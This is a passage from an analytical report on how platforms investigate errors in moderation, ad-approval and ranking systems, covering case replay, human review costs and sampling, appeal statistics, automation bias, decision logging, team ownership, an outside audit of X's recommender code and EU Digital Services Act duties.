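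Investigators can attribute an error with confidence only if they can rerun the case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a log can't distinguish a step that caused a failure from one that merely appears in failed runs, so investigators have to change the suspected step and run the system again. They also found that a rerun can go wrong without anyone noticing.

The test used tasks in which software tools fail at random, with a fixed script in place of a language model. The researchers saved 24 states partway through and restored them. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases. At a 20% failure rate, they differed in 20 of the 24. Five restored copies of the same state always matched each other, so comparing only the copies would have wrongly suggested that the method worked. The saved states left out the system's position in its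 sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that position too, every rerun matched the original.

Investigators should rerun a case without changes before correcting anything. If the result changes anyway, a different result after a correction may have nothing to do with the correction. Suppose a language-model judge approved a scam ad but would block it in 30% of reruns. A correction that does nothing would then appear to work 30% of the time, so investigators should run both the original and corrected versions many times.

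A platform can't rerun past user activity with a better ranker, but it can estimate how many views of an ad that ranker would have prevented by recalculating the recorded auctions with corrected predictions. This method could overstate the number, because an ad that loses auctions in the morning has more money left to bid in the afternoon.

Even a successful rerun shows only that a change would have prevented the error. *ReplayRCA* (2026) credits a diagnosis if its proposed change works on replay, and notes that such a diagnosis may not identify the earliest cause. A rule blocking every ad from the scammer's country would have prevented all 100,000 views, but the lack of such a rule wasn't what went wrong.

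People must also be able to understand and correct what passes between components. They can fix a list of words or a label on a post, but not an embedding, because nobody can tell what its 256 numbers should have been. Nushi and colleagues suggest drawing the boundaries between components where people can read the data. In X's feed, for example, an investigator could treat the whole search for candidates as one component, add the missing bridge post to the shortlist by hand and rerun the ranker. That would show whether the search was at fault, but not which part of it.

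The hardest requirement to meet is a standard for what each component should have produced. Kästner and colleagues contrast machine learning with software that calculates taxes. If a tax return is wrong, someone can check the income, the deductions and the final form in turn, and trace the error to the first component whose output was wrong given its input. A learned model has no specification that defines the correct output for each input, and its developers expect it to be wrong some of the time.

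A score of 0.70 for an ad that turned out to be a scam isn't necessarily a mistake, since even a well-calibrated classifier gives that score to many scams. An investigator needs other evidence to conclude that the score should have been 0.93, such as the scores of very similar ads or the judgement of reviewers who saw only what the classifier saw. The correct threshold for refusing ads depends on how the company weighs victims' losses against those of honest advertisers. The platform can test the ranker's predictions over many showings but can seldom say what a single prediction should have been.

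These choices can change the result. Suppose the team that owns the refusal line persuades the investigator that the correct score was 0.97. By that standard, correcting the classifier alone would have blocked the ad, so the classifier's share rises from 30,000 views to 70,000, the ranker's falls from 40,000 to 30,000, and the refusal line's falls to zero. Each team has a reason to argue for the standard that clears it, so a company should decide how to set these standards before it has a case to investigate.

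## Human review: which outputs to check and what checking can find

A company can investigate a few errors in detail, but a large platform makes millions of decisions a day, and people can review only a small share of them. A reviewer can decide a case before the system acts, or reconsider it afterwards if somebody appeals. Reviewers can also check a random sample of all decisions. Analysts can use statistics or experiments to compare many cases and find errors that don't show in any single case.

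### Which review suits which output

Human review before a system acts is worth the effort when the harm from a mistake would be hard to undo. A campaign can't recover the days it loses while its account is down, even if the account is later restored. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026), a body that Meta funds to rule on its moderation decisions, criticised the company for two such mistakes. Meta had removed the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, ahead of the midterm elections. Its fraud enforcement had also affected the ad accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was standing for re-election.

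Meta's cross-check programme sends decisions about designated accounts to a person before the company acts. The Board said it was unclear why No Kings wasn't in the programme. A referral band can't replace cross-check, because it selects only cases with uncertain scores and so misses those where the classifier is confident but wrong. Platforms therefore also need to refer some cases based on how the action would affect people. A list of important accounts is one way to do this, but a shop that depends on Instagram sales can suffer just as much from a wrongful ban and won't be on the list. Referring every permanent ban of a long-standing account would cover both kinds of account.

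Human review of most single-post removals can wait for an appeal, because the post can be restored. Reviewers need to check a random sample of approvals, because an advertiser whose scam ad is approved won't appeal.

Reviewers can rarely judge a single post's place in a feed, but they can judge a ranker's choices as a group if they don't know which ones it chose. Waterschoot (2023), in *Hybrid moderation in the newsroom*, tested a model that helps moderators at the Dutch news site NU.nl find reader comments worth featuring. The test covered 30 articles and mixed the model's picks with an equal number of random comments. Four moderators each judged the comments on 15 of the articles. They found at least one comment worth featuring among the model's picks for all but one article, but they did not choose 42% of the comments that NU.nl had originally featured. Agreement among the moderators was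 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so one moderator's disagreement with the model would have been weak evidence that the model was wrong.

A personalised feed is even harder to review, because the reviewer would have to know what each user wants. Experiments and statistics are usually the only way to evaluate one.

| Output | Most suitable review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | A person decides first | Slow and expensive |
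| Removed post | Appeal, plus a random sample of removals | Many people never appeal |
| Approved ad, or post left up | Random sample, weighted by views | Rare errors need large samples |
| Demotion or spam label | Random sample of labels | The user may not know about it |
| Order of a feed | Experiment or statistics | Can't settle one person's complaint |
| Published AI answer | Random sample, checked against sources | Users have already read the answer |

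### What a day of review costs

If a service handles 10 million items a day and refers 0.5% of them to human reviewers, they get 50,000 cases a day. At two minutes each, that is about 1,670 hours of work. A reviewer who spends seven hours of a shift on cases can close 210, so the service needs about 240 reviewers at work every day. To cover weekends, it must employ about 335, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

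The team has little spare capacity. If a wave of scams raises referrals by 10%, to 55,000 a day, the 240 reviewers fall behind by 4,600 cases a day. After a month, 138,000 cases are waiting, nearly three days' work for the whole team. The managers can hire more reviewers, refer fewer cases or shorten each review. Cutting the time per case to 90 seconds would let the team close 67,200 cases a day, enough to keep up, but it would leave reviewers little time to do more than glance at the item and the system's verdict.

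### What a random sample buys

Sampling takes far less work. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that *n* random cases contain no errors is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. Reviewing 299 cases, about ten hours' work, therefore gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the service, so 299 cases would also be enough for a platform a hundred times larger.

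Measuring an error rate takes more cases than finding a single error. To estimate a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, reviewers need about 1,500 cases. The overall rate can also be low even when the rate for one language or rule is high. A platform with 20 languages and ten rules that wanted 299 cases for every combination would need 59,800, which is more than a day's referrals in the example above, but it could spread them over a month.

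These figures are correct only if reviewers recognise every error they see. If they notice only 60% of the wrong decisions, they need to check 498 cases to have the same chance of finding one.

Meta audits a sample of its own removals. Two people sometimes label the same item, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026. The figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) were more than 90% and more than 87%. Roughly one removal in 11 or 12 was therefore still wrong in 2026. Meta also reports this kind of mistake as a share of all content, which gives a figure of less than 0.1%.

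A quarterly average can hide a short failure. In late 2025 a bug at Meta more than doubled wrongful removals for what the company called "a very brief period". If the share of wrong removals rose from 9% to 18% for three days, the quarterly average would rise only to about 9.3%. A daily sample of 300 removals would show around 54 errors instead of 27, an increase somebody should notice on the first day.

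The measured rate of violations also depends on how reviewers label the samples. Meta reported that adult nudity on Instagram appeared to increase, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, because it had changed its labelers' training and working methods. A platform can detect this kind of shift by having reviewers periodically relabel a fixed set of old cases. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure how common violations are. This makes larger samples practical, but a model related to the one that removes posts may miss the same violations.

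Even where AI does most of the work, people are still needed as a standard of comparison. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that before deploying each new model, the company compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. To continue these comparisons, it will need to keep enough of those reviewers in enough languages.

### Why appeals are a biased sample

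People appeal only if they know about an action, care about it and think an appeal might help. In a hypothetical example, a platform removes 10,000 posts, 900 of them wrongly. Half of the wrongly treated users appeal, as do 5% of the others, producing 450 justified appeals and 455 unjustified ones. Even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they reverse about 50% of the appealed removals, while the true error rate is 9%. If half of the users with justified appeals then lose faith in the process and stop appealing, the reversal rate drops to 33% and the platform appears to have improved, even though its error rate is still 9%.

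A platform's own checks and outside appeals can give very different results, as figures for TikTok show. TikTok's checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions. Social Media Today also reported that Appeals Centre Europe, one of the out-of-court bodies that EU users can turn to, overturned 41 of the 83 TikTok removals for which it saw the content. Both figures could be right, because users send the Appeals Centre the decisions they find most objectionable.

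The main European figures, given below, come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), and *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, which covers User Rights, a Berlin body similar to Appeals Centre Europe.

| Who reviewed the decisions | Period | Decided against the platform |
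|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own complaint systems | Since the DSA took effect | 30% |
| Out-of-court bodies (Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases) | First half of 2025 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all cases where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content removed | Same | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content left up | Same | 63% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, accounts suspended | Same | 35% |
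| User Rights, cases it reviewed on substance | 2025 | 72% |

The higher figures these bodies could quote mean less. The Appeals Centre made about 10,300 decisions, but in 72% of them the platform hadn't sent the content, so the Appeals Centre found for the user by default. Counting those cases, users won 88% of the time. User Rights reports 84% when it includes decisions it made without a full review. Some of Eder's co-authors work for User Rights and the others for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so they have an interest in showing that outside review is useful, though they also publish the lower figure.

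Winning a dispute doesn't always change the platform's decision, because the rulings aren't binding. Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched User Rights' view in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of cases involving Meta's platforms.

A user whose item is wrongly approved never appeals, but someone who reported the item can. Automattic counts these appeals separately for Tumblr, its blogging site, in *Appeals by Reporters*. At the Appeals Centre, 39% of eligible disputes were requests to remove something the platform had left up. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 36 of 45 cases about suspected scams.

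These disputes reveal some missed violations, but only those that someone notices and disputes. About half of the left-up items that the Appeals Centre examined came from three organisations that campaign on hate speech and related problems. Two-thirds of all the items examined concerned hate speech. A scam in a language that no such group monitors might produce no disputes, even if it cheated many people.

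The Oversight Board's cases are even less representative. The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals (*2024 Annual Report*, 2025). It picks cases that raise wider questions, so the share of Meta's decisions it overturns does not indicate Meta's error rate.

The Board has more influence when it gets Meta to change a rule. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous, and the word led to more removals than any other. After Meta took the Board's advice and relaxed the rule, the Board's analysts found that daily posts containing the word rose by 19.5% among the widely viewed posts they tracked. Individual appeals would not have had that effect, because reviewers who applied the old rule correctly would have upheld the removals.

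### Do reviewers correct the system or follow it?

A person who checks a machine's decision may go along with it even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans using suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

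Overall accuracy would hide most of this. If the suggestions were right 90% of the time, the experienced group would grade about 79% of scans correctly. Yet they would misgrade more than half of the scans where the machine was wrong, which are the cases human review is meant to catch.

The design of the review task also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues ran an annotation experiment with 2,784 people, some of whom had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an AI suggestion as wrong. The extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A moderation tool that takes one click to agree and a form to disagree probably has a similar effect, especially on reviewers with two minutes per case. The experiment also found that participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

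Reviewers don't always follow bad advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also knew what the caller had said, which may have helped them notice a score that didn't fit. But having other information isn't always enough, since the radiologists followed bad advice even with the scans in front of them.

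None of these studies tested professional moderators, so a platform should test its own. If reviewers uphold 97% of the system's decisions, the system may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving its decisions without checking them. To find out, the platform can hide the system's verdict from a random half of the reviewers. If those reviewers disagree with the system in 12% of cases and the others in only 4%, seeing the verdict is changing what people decide. Senior reviewers then have to settle the disputed cases to show which group is right more often. The platform can also add cases it knows the system got wrong to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

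### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The promise of a human check also makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, because the check seems to take care of the flaws, and it lets the agency blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would require the agency first to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works, then to submit both to public scrutiny.

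*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists roles for reviewers beyond correcting errors, such as giving reasons, slowing a process down and treating the person affected with dignity. Someone who has lost an account with ten years of family photos may want a person to consider her explanation, even if the outcome is the same. But a human review doesn't give her that if the reviewer has no time to read what she wrote.

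Another answer is that oversight can work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) says that the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions and suitable intentions. Much of Green's objection then becomes a question of how to design oversight, and the hotline study suggests that it can be designed well.

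Green wrote about governments, which can often decide not to use an algorithm. A service with 10 million items a day can't check everything by hand, though it can choose not to automate particular actions, such as permanent bans. Green's demand for evidence still largely applies to platforms. Meta's policy of leaving appeals over disabled accounts to people is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often those people disagree with the AI, or how often they should. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists a 2026 case in which the Board raised concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts.

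### What a reviewer needs to see

For their Ofcom study *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023) interviewed platforms and software suppliers and found that most run each item through many tagging systems, then apply business rules to the tags. A reviewer who sees only the resulting label can check just the last of these steps.

Suppose an approval engine suspends a bicycle shop's advertising account for "fraud". The reviewer sees only that label and an ad showing a bicycle at a plausible price, so she has to guess whether the system used information she can't see.

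A fuller view would show the reviewer that the ad itself scored 0.08, while a separate account classifier gave the shop 0.91 against a threshold of 0.90. One of that classifier's inputs was that the shop's payment card had also appeared on a banned account. She can then check both the card and the threshold. If the card belonged to the shop's previous owner, she can restore the account and tell the team that runs the account classifier. If somebody lowered the threshold from 0.95 last week, many other honest shops may have lost their accounts too, and the person who changed it needs to know.

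The reviewer needs to know which component acted, what score it gave, what the threshold was and what inputs it received. The reviewer should see the inputs themselves, because an explanation written by a language model may leave out what drove the score.

Account suspensions show why the earlier steps matter. Suppose a platform closes an account after five violations, each finding has a 9% chance of being wrong, as on Facebook, and the errors are unrelated. The chance that at least one of the five is wrong is then 38%, but a reviewer who looks only at the fifth post will find a mistake in 9% of cases. Outside reviewers often can't check even that last post. The Appeals Centre asks platforms for it, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases.

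Showing the reviewer more can bias her, since she may see a score of 0.91 and conclude that the shop is fraudulent before looking at anything else. The simplest remedy is to show her the scores only after she has recorded a judgement based on the item and the account's history. To save time, the platform could open the full record only when her judgement differs from the system's. If that happens in 15% of the 50,000 daily cases and adds three minutes each time, the extra work comes to 375 hours a day, which would take about 54 more reviewers. The platform should also open the full record for a random sample of the cases where she and the system agree, because the same signal may have misled both.

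## Records, named owners and outside audits

The reviewer in the bicycle shop case could compare a score of 0.91 with a threshold of 0.90 only because the platform had stored both numbers. The platform might not be able to reproduce them a week later, because by then engineers may have retrained the classifier, someone may have moved the threshold, or the shop may have changed its ad.

To reconstruct the suspension, an investigator would need roughly this record:

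| What to store | Entry for the bicycle shop | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Item version | Copy of the ad and the page it linked to | Whether the shop changed them later |
| Model versions and scores | Ad classifier, version 12: 0.08; account classifier, version 31: 0.91 | Which model led to the suspension |
| Inputs | Payment card matches a banned account | Whether the match was right |
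| Threshold in force | 0.90, lowered from 0.95 last week, and by whom | Whether the shop would have passed before |
| Prompt and output | Full text, if a language model took part | Whether the instructions fitted the policy |
| Experiment group | Group B, which tests the lower threshold | Whether similar shops got different treatment |
| Human step | Reviewer's judgement before and after seeing the scores | Whether the scores changed her mind |

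The experiment group is easy to leave out of the record. If the fraud team was testing a threshold of 0.90 on half its advertisers and keeping 0.95 for the rest, an identical shop in the other half would still have its account. An investigator who looked up the threshold and found 0.95 might wrongly conclude that the approval engine had malfunctioned.

Records have to include a language model's output as well as its prompt. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, examined the code that attaches stored Grok labels to posts on X. Grok labels each post once, so someone who reruns the model later may get a different label from the one X used. Labels can also disappear. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence, a label in X's August 2026 code has fields for an expiry date, the countries where it applies and any experiment it belongs to.

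Storing all this takes little space for moderation and approval. At 5 kilobytes per decision, 10 million decisions a day take up 50 gigabytes. Feeds need much more. If 100 million people each open a feed ten times a day, and the ranker makes 60 predictions for each of 2,000 candidate posts, the predictions alone fill about 240 terabytes a day at two bytes each. Keeping full records for one feed in a thousand cuts that to 240 gigabytes. The platform then can't explain most individual feeds, but it can still study patterns across them, where ranking errors tend to show up.

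Detailed logs also carry a privacy risk. The code that Bekavac and Mayer read can count how many left-wing, right-wing and neutral posts X serves to each user and log the totals under the user's ID. This logging is off by default, and they found nothing in the code that uses the political label for ranking. But anyone with access to such a log could infer a lot about a user's politics. A platform can restrict access and delete old records, but it should keep them for at least as long as people can appeal.

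### Following a decision through the system

Separate logs from each component may not show how one decision led to another. Singh, Cobbe and Norval use the term "decision provenance" for a record of how data and decisions flow between components, including across companies. In Bekavac and Mayer's summary, inspecting a single model isn't enough to hold anyone to account.

An ordinary log would show that the account classifier received a card match. A provenance record would also link that match to the earlier ban, and the ban to the score and the reviewer behind it. If the ban was a mistake, the shop's suspension probably was too.

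The links are just as useful for tracing a decision's later effects. The same ban may have raised the fraud scores of 40 other accounts that shared an address or phone number with the banned one. The platform could recheck all 40 at once instead of waiting for each owner to complain.

### Why nobody owns the outcome

At a large company, one team might train the account classifier, another might set the threshold, a payments team might supply the card matches, and a fourth team might run the ad ranker, while an outside supplier provides the language model that answers appeals. The shop can lose its account even if each of them does its job properly. The payments team correctly reported that the card had appeared on a banned account, but didn't know how much the match would raise the score. The threshold team chose 0.90 using error rates from the previous classifier.

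In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described "many hands" as a barrier to accountability in computing. When many people contribute to a system, it may be impossible to find one person whose actions fully explain a harm, so nobody answers for it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses after a combination of software, design and management failures.

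Outside suppliers make this worse. Cobbe, Veale and Singh studied "algorithmic supply chains", in which several organisations each provide part of a system. They call the limit of what one organisation can see its "accountability horizon". Building on that work, Neumann and Singh point out that each party usually sees and controls only the parts it manages. A supplier may not know that a customer uses its spam score to close accounts. The customer may think of a moderation service as one component when it contains a model, filters, review queues and custom settings. If the supplier changed a filter without changing the model's version number, the change would not appear in the customer's log.

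### Owners, notice and rollback

Every decision rule should have a named owner who can explain, for example, why a threshold is 0.90 and has the authority to change it. Someone else should own the overall outcome, such as the number of honest advertisers who lose their accounts, whichever component caused it. That person needs the power to overrule the component teams, because otherwise they would be blamed for outcomes they can't change.

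The teams also have to know who uses their output. Before releasing a new classifier, its team should tell everyone downstream how many decisions would change, because the threshold's owner can't tell from "average precision rose by 2%" whether to move the threshold. In their contracts, companies can ask suppliers for the same notice and for the option to keep using an old version while they test the new one.

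Before release, the company should also compare the whole system's final decisions under the old and new versions. If the new version would suspend 900 accounts and the old one 600, people should review a sample of the accounts that the two versions treat differently. Feeds also need a live trial on a small group of users. When several teams plan to release changes on the same day, it helps to keep a control group on the old versions and stagger the changes so their effects can be measured separately.

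Rolling back a bad release can itself cause errors. In a hypothetical case, the old classifier gives 1% of honest ads a score above 0.9 and 4% a score above 0.7. Its replacement produces lower scores, so the approval team lowers the refusal threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. The replacement then develops a fault, and engineers restore the old classifier without resetting the threshold. The system now refuses 4,000 of every 100,000 honest ads, compared with 1,000 at the original threshold. Companies should store compatible versions of models, thresholds and prompts as a set and restore them together.

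Restoring the software doesn't reinstate anyone's account, so the outcome's owner still has to use the logs to find the people affected and decide their cases again.

### What the standards ask

The AI Risk Management Framework, a widely used voluntary standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, covers part of this. It recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems, document who is responsible for what, and map the risks of every component of a system, including components from other companies. It also recommends assigning responsibility for switching off a system that isn't working as intended.

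ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and outside bodies can certify that a company meets them. Its list of controls includes defined roles, event logs, monitoring, and a division of responsibilities between a company and its suppliers. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

Both standards let the company decide where to draw the boundaries between systems. A platform could document its classifier and its ranker as two systems, each with an owner and a log, and leave the threshold between them without an owner. Neither standard specifies how to test several models together, how much notice one team owes another, or what error rate is acceptable. Certification is evidence that a company has a process for managing AI, but it doesn't measure how many honest shops lose their accounts.

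### An outside audit of X's code

Outsiders rarely get to inspect a platform's components. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, of which only one, a study of news apps, had examined source code. In November 2026 they published a method for auditing a recommender's code and tried it on X's recommender.

The audit covered the older code that X released in September 2025, not the rewritten system that X began publishing in January 2026 and expanded in August, so its results may not apply to the current feed. The audit had begun before the new version came out, and X's help pages still referred to the older code.

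The older release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the finished feed. For each component that helped to assemble it, they traced the data back through its sources until they either found the full explanation or reached something X hadn't released. They then sorted the components into four tiers.

| Tier | What an outsider can see | Example |
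|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | Posts older than 48 hours are ineligible |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | A discount for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow |
| III. Interface only | That the code calls another service, and what comes back | Grok's spam label |
| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

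Bekavac and Mayer found 13 "dead ends", where running code depends on something missing from the release. These include the ranking models, the definitions of Grok's labels and the production values of 30 ranking weights, which the published code sets to zero. The researchers conclude that the components that decide filtering and ranking fall into the two least inspectable tiers. Their inventory differs slightly, putting ten of the dead ends in those tiers but the ranking weights in the more inspectable tier II, because the formula is visible and only the numbers are missing.

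X's paid blue checkmark shows how a rule can become harder to inspect. If an author had the checkmark, the 2023 code multiplied their posts' scores by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. In the 2025 version, those multipliers no longer run and the ranking model receives the author's checkmark status as an input. Nobody outside X can tell whether it raises the score, lowers it or does nothing. Someone with access to the model could find out by scoring the same posts with the checkmark switched on and off.

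The audit also checked whether the 2025 feed uses the old code that X left in the release. That code includes 36 references to settings that the release doesn't define, but the feed never runs it. An auditor who skipped this check could easily have accused X of hiding rules it no longer used.

Bekavac and Mayer ask platforms to publish the values they use in production, mark which code is live, and update releases whenever the real system changes. For language models, they also ask for the prompts and error rates for each label. Auditors would need the stored outputs too, because even with Grok's full prompts and model they couldn't reproduce an old label with certainty.

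### What X shows its users

X's August 2026 release came with "Under the Hood", a tool that lets some users download a report on labels that may limit the reach of their posts. It was initially open to a random test group whose accounts were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times in the previous month.

Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026) describes one of these reports. The blogger had posted 383 times in July, and X had labelled two of the posts as possible spam, so it didn't recommend them to people who didn't follow him. The account itself had no labels. The report didn't identify the two posts, and it came as a data file that many people would struggle to read.

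From a report like this, the cyclist might learn that X had labelled one of her 30 posts as spam, but not that it was the one about the bridge, so she couldn't easily argue that the label was wrong. A report with no labels wouldn't prove that her posts had reached people normally, because it leaves out ranking scores.

X has since extended the tool to show users restrictions that result from local laws, according to Engadget's *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (2026).

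### Is published code enough?

X says it wants people to be able to judge whether it limits their reach and whether the system is fair. According to Social Media Today, its product chief, Keith Coleman, suggested that users give a language model the code and their account data and ask it what affects their posts. Musk has said that no other social media company publishes its algorithm like this. His claim has some merit, since nobody could have done Bekavac and Mayer's audit on Instagram or TikTok.

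Researchers had complained that the January release looked more useful than it was. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, the computer scientist John Thickstun called the code "redacted" and said it gave a "pretense" of transparency because nobody could use it for a real audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks, said researchers had the code but not the model needed to run it. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, since a model trained on biased data may remain biased regardless of the code around it.

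Gregor Wiedemann similarly argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that a preference programmers once wrote into the code can now be part of a trained model, where reading the code won't reveal it. He thinks X's model has learned to favour angry, right-wing content because it attracts replies, but no one can confirm or refute that from the published code.

In its August release, X answered part of the criticism by including the weights in the ranking formula. X still hasn't released the weights that the ranking model it uses learned in training. It has released only a small demonstration model of about 3 gigabytes, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*. The prompts for Grox, X's labelling service, are also missing, and outsiders can't verify that X runs the published code.

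X's concern about spammers is a good reason not to publish the prompts, but it doesn't justify keeping them from an auditor who works on X's premises under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could also test the production model and check a sample of stored labels without X having to publish anything.

### What independent audits have found

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to hire an independent auditor every year. For *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Gjorgjiev (2026) had access to reports on 21 services from the second round of audits, in 2025. Nineteen of the services got a negative overall opinion. Only the pornography site Stripchat got a fully positive one, and Snapchat's was positive with comments.

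A single failed requirement makes an audit's overall verdict negative. Auditors gave negative opinions on only 6% of requirements, down from 11% a year earlier. If a platform had a 6% chance of failing each of 75 requirements, and the failures were unrelated, it would have about a 1% chance of passing them all. The findings on each requirement are therefore much more informative than the overall verdict.

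The accounting firm BDO gave X a negative opinion for the ten months to June 2025, but BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) attributes this to ten requirements that BDO couldn't test because the European Commission was investigating them. They included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections or children. BDO's conclusions on the 51 requirements it tested fully were all positive or positive with comments. Those requirements included the rules on explaining the recommender to users and offering a feed without profiling. X set the benchmarks for its own compliance, so a positive conclusion on explaining the recommender doesn't mean that an outsider could work out how it ranks posts.

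Other auditors had similar difficulty with systemic risks. In the first round of audits, they mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks and linked each risk to a countermeasure, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). They declined to give an opinion on whether four providers under investigation had met these duties.

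The audits of recommenders are hard to compare. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that auditors used different terms and expectations for the same requirements. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors used techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure once. These work reasonably well for an accounting system that stays the same until someone changes it, but a recommender's behaviour depends on its users and changes as it learns.

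Documents can also be wrong about what a system does. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who confirmed only that TikTok gives explanations would have missed this. Solarova and colleagues propose creating simulated users, controlling their behavior and recording what the recommender shows them. To test whether a platform uses children's profiles to target ads at them, an auditor could give simulated teenagers different interests and see whether their ads differ.

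The most common moderation failure was in how platforms answer people who report content. KPMG, an accounting firm that also carries out such audits, found that 43% of the 2024/2025 reports gave a negative opinion on the rule that platforms must promptly tell these people the decision and explain how to challenge it. Someone who never hears back is unlikely to appeal, which makes missed violations harder to find. Zornetta (2026) studied the audit reports of 19 providers and also found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices, which is another reason for caution about the accuracy figures that platforms publish.

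The 2026 risk reports under the Digital Services Act were still coming out in early December. Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the reports measure platforms against the risks listed in the law and don't establish whether users are safe. X acknowledges in its risk assessment that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but treats this mostly as a problem with images made elsewhere, even though the European Commission is investigating the ones that Grok made on X.

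## How the law treats each output

Most duties in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the law those auditors test platforms against, depend on what a platform does to people and their content, regardless of which model does it. If X labels the cyclist's post as spam and shows it to fewer people, it has restricted her content and must give her reasons. If the ranker only predicts that few people will like the post, X only has to give her a general description of how its feed works, even if she loses just as many readers.

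One system can therefore fall under several laws at once. These are the main European rules:

| What the system does | Main rule | What the person affected can get |
|---|---|---|
| Removes or demotes a post for breaking a rule, or closes an account | DSA, Articles 17 and 20 | Reasons, and a complaint that staff supervise |
| Orders a feed by predicted interest | DSA, Article 27 | A general explanation of the main criteria |
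| Scores a person in a way that settles a serious outcome | GDPR, Article 22 | Human review and a chance to contest the result |
| Shows somebody else's illegal ad | DSA, Article 6, and national law | A claim against the platform, if it has no exemption |
| Publishes its own model's text | National law; AI Act, Article 50 | A claim over false statements; notice that AI is involved |

### Reasons and complaints

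The DSA defines content moderation to include demoting content and cutting off a creator's advertising income, as well as removing content and closing accounts. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts something because it is illegal or against the platform's own terms must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the platform applied, how the user can challenge the decision, and what part automation played in finding the content and making the decision.

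The platform doesn't have to name the component, the score or the threshold. The bicycle shop might learn only that an automated system had suspended its account for fraud. But Article 17 requires enough detail for the user to challenge the decision effectively, which is a good argument for telling the shop about the payment card. Platforms don't have to explain decisions about "deceptive high-volume commercial content", an exception meant to keep explanations from spammers. An honest shop that a classifier mistakes for a spam network could be denied an explanation too.

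Users have at least six months to complain under Article 20, and so do people who reported something that the platform left up. The first decision can be fully automatic, but Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint, which the platform can't make solely by automated means. A language model can still draft the answer. The Act sets no minimum time for human review, so a reviewer with 90 seconds per case might satisfy the wording without catching many mistakes. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

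### Duties that cover the whole feed

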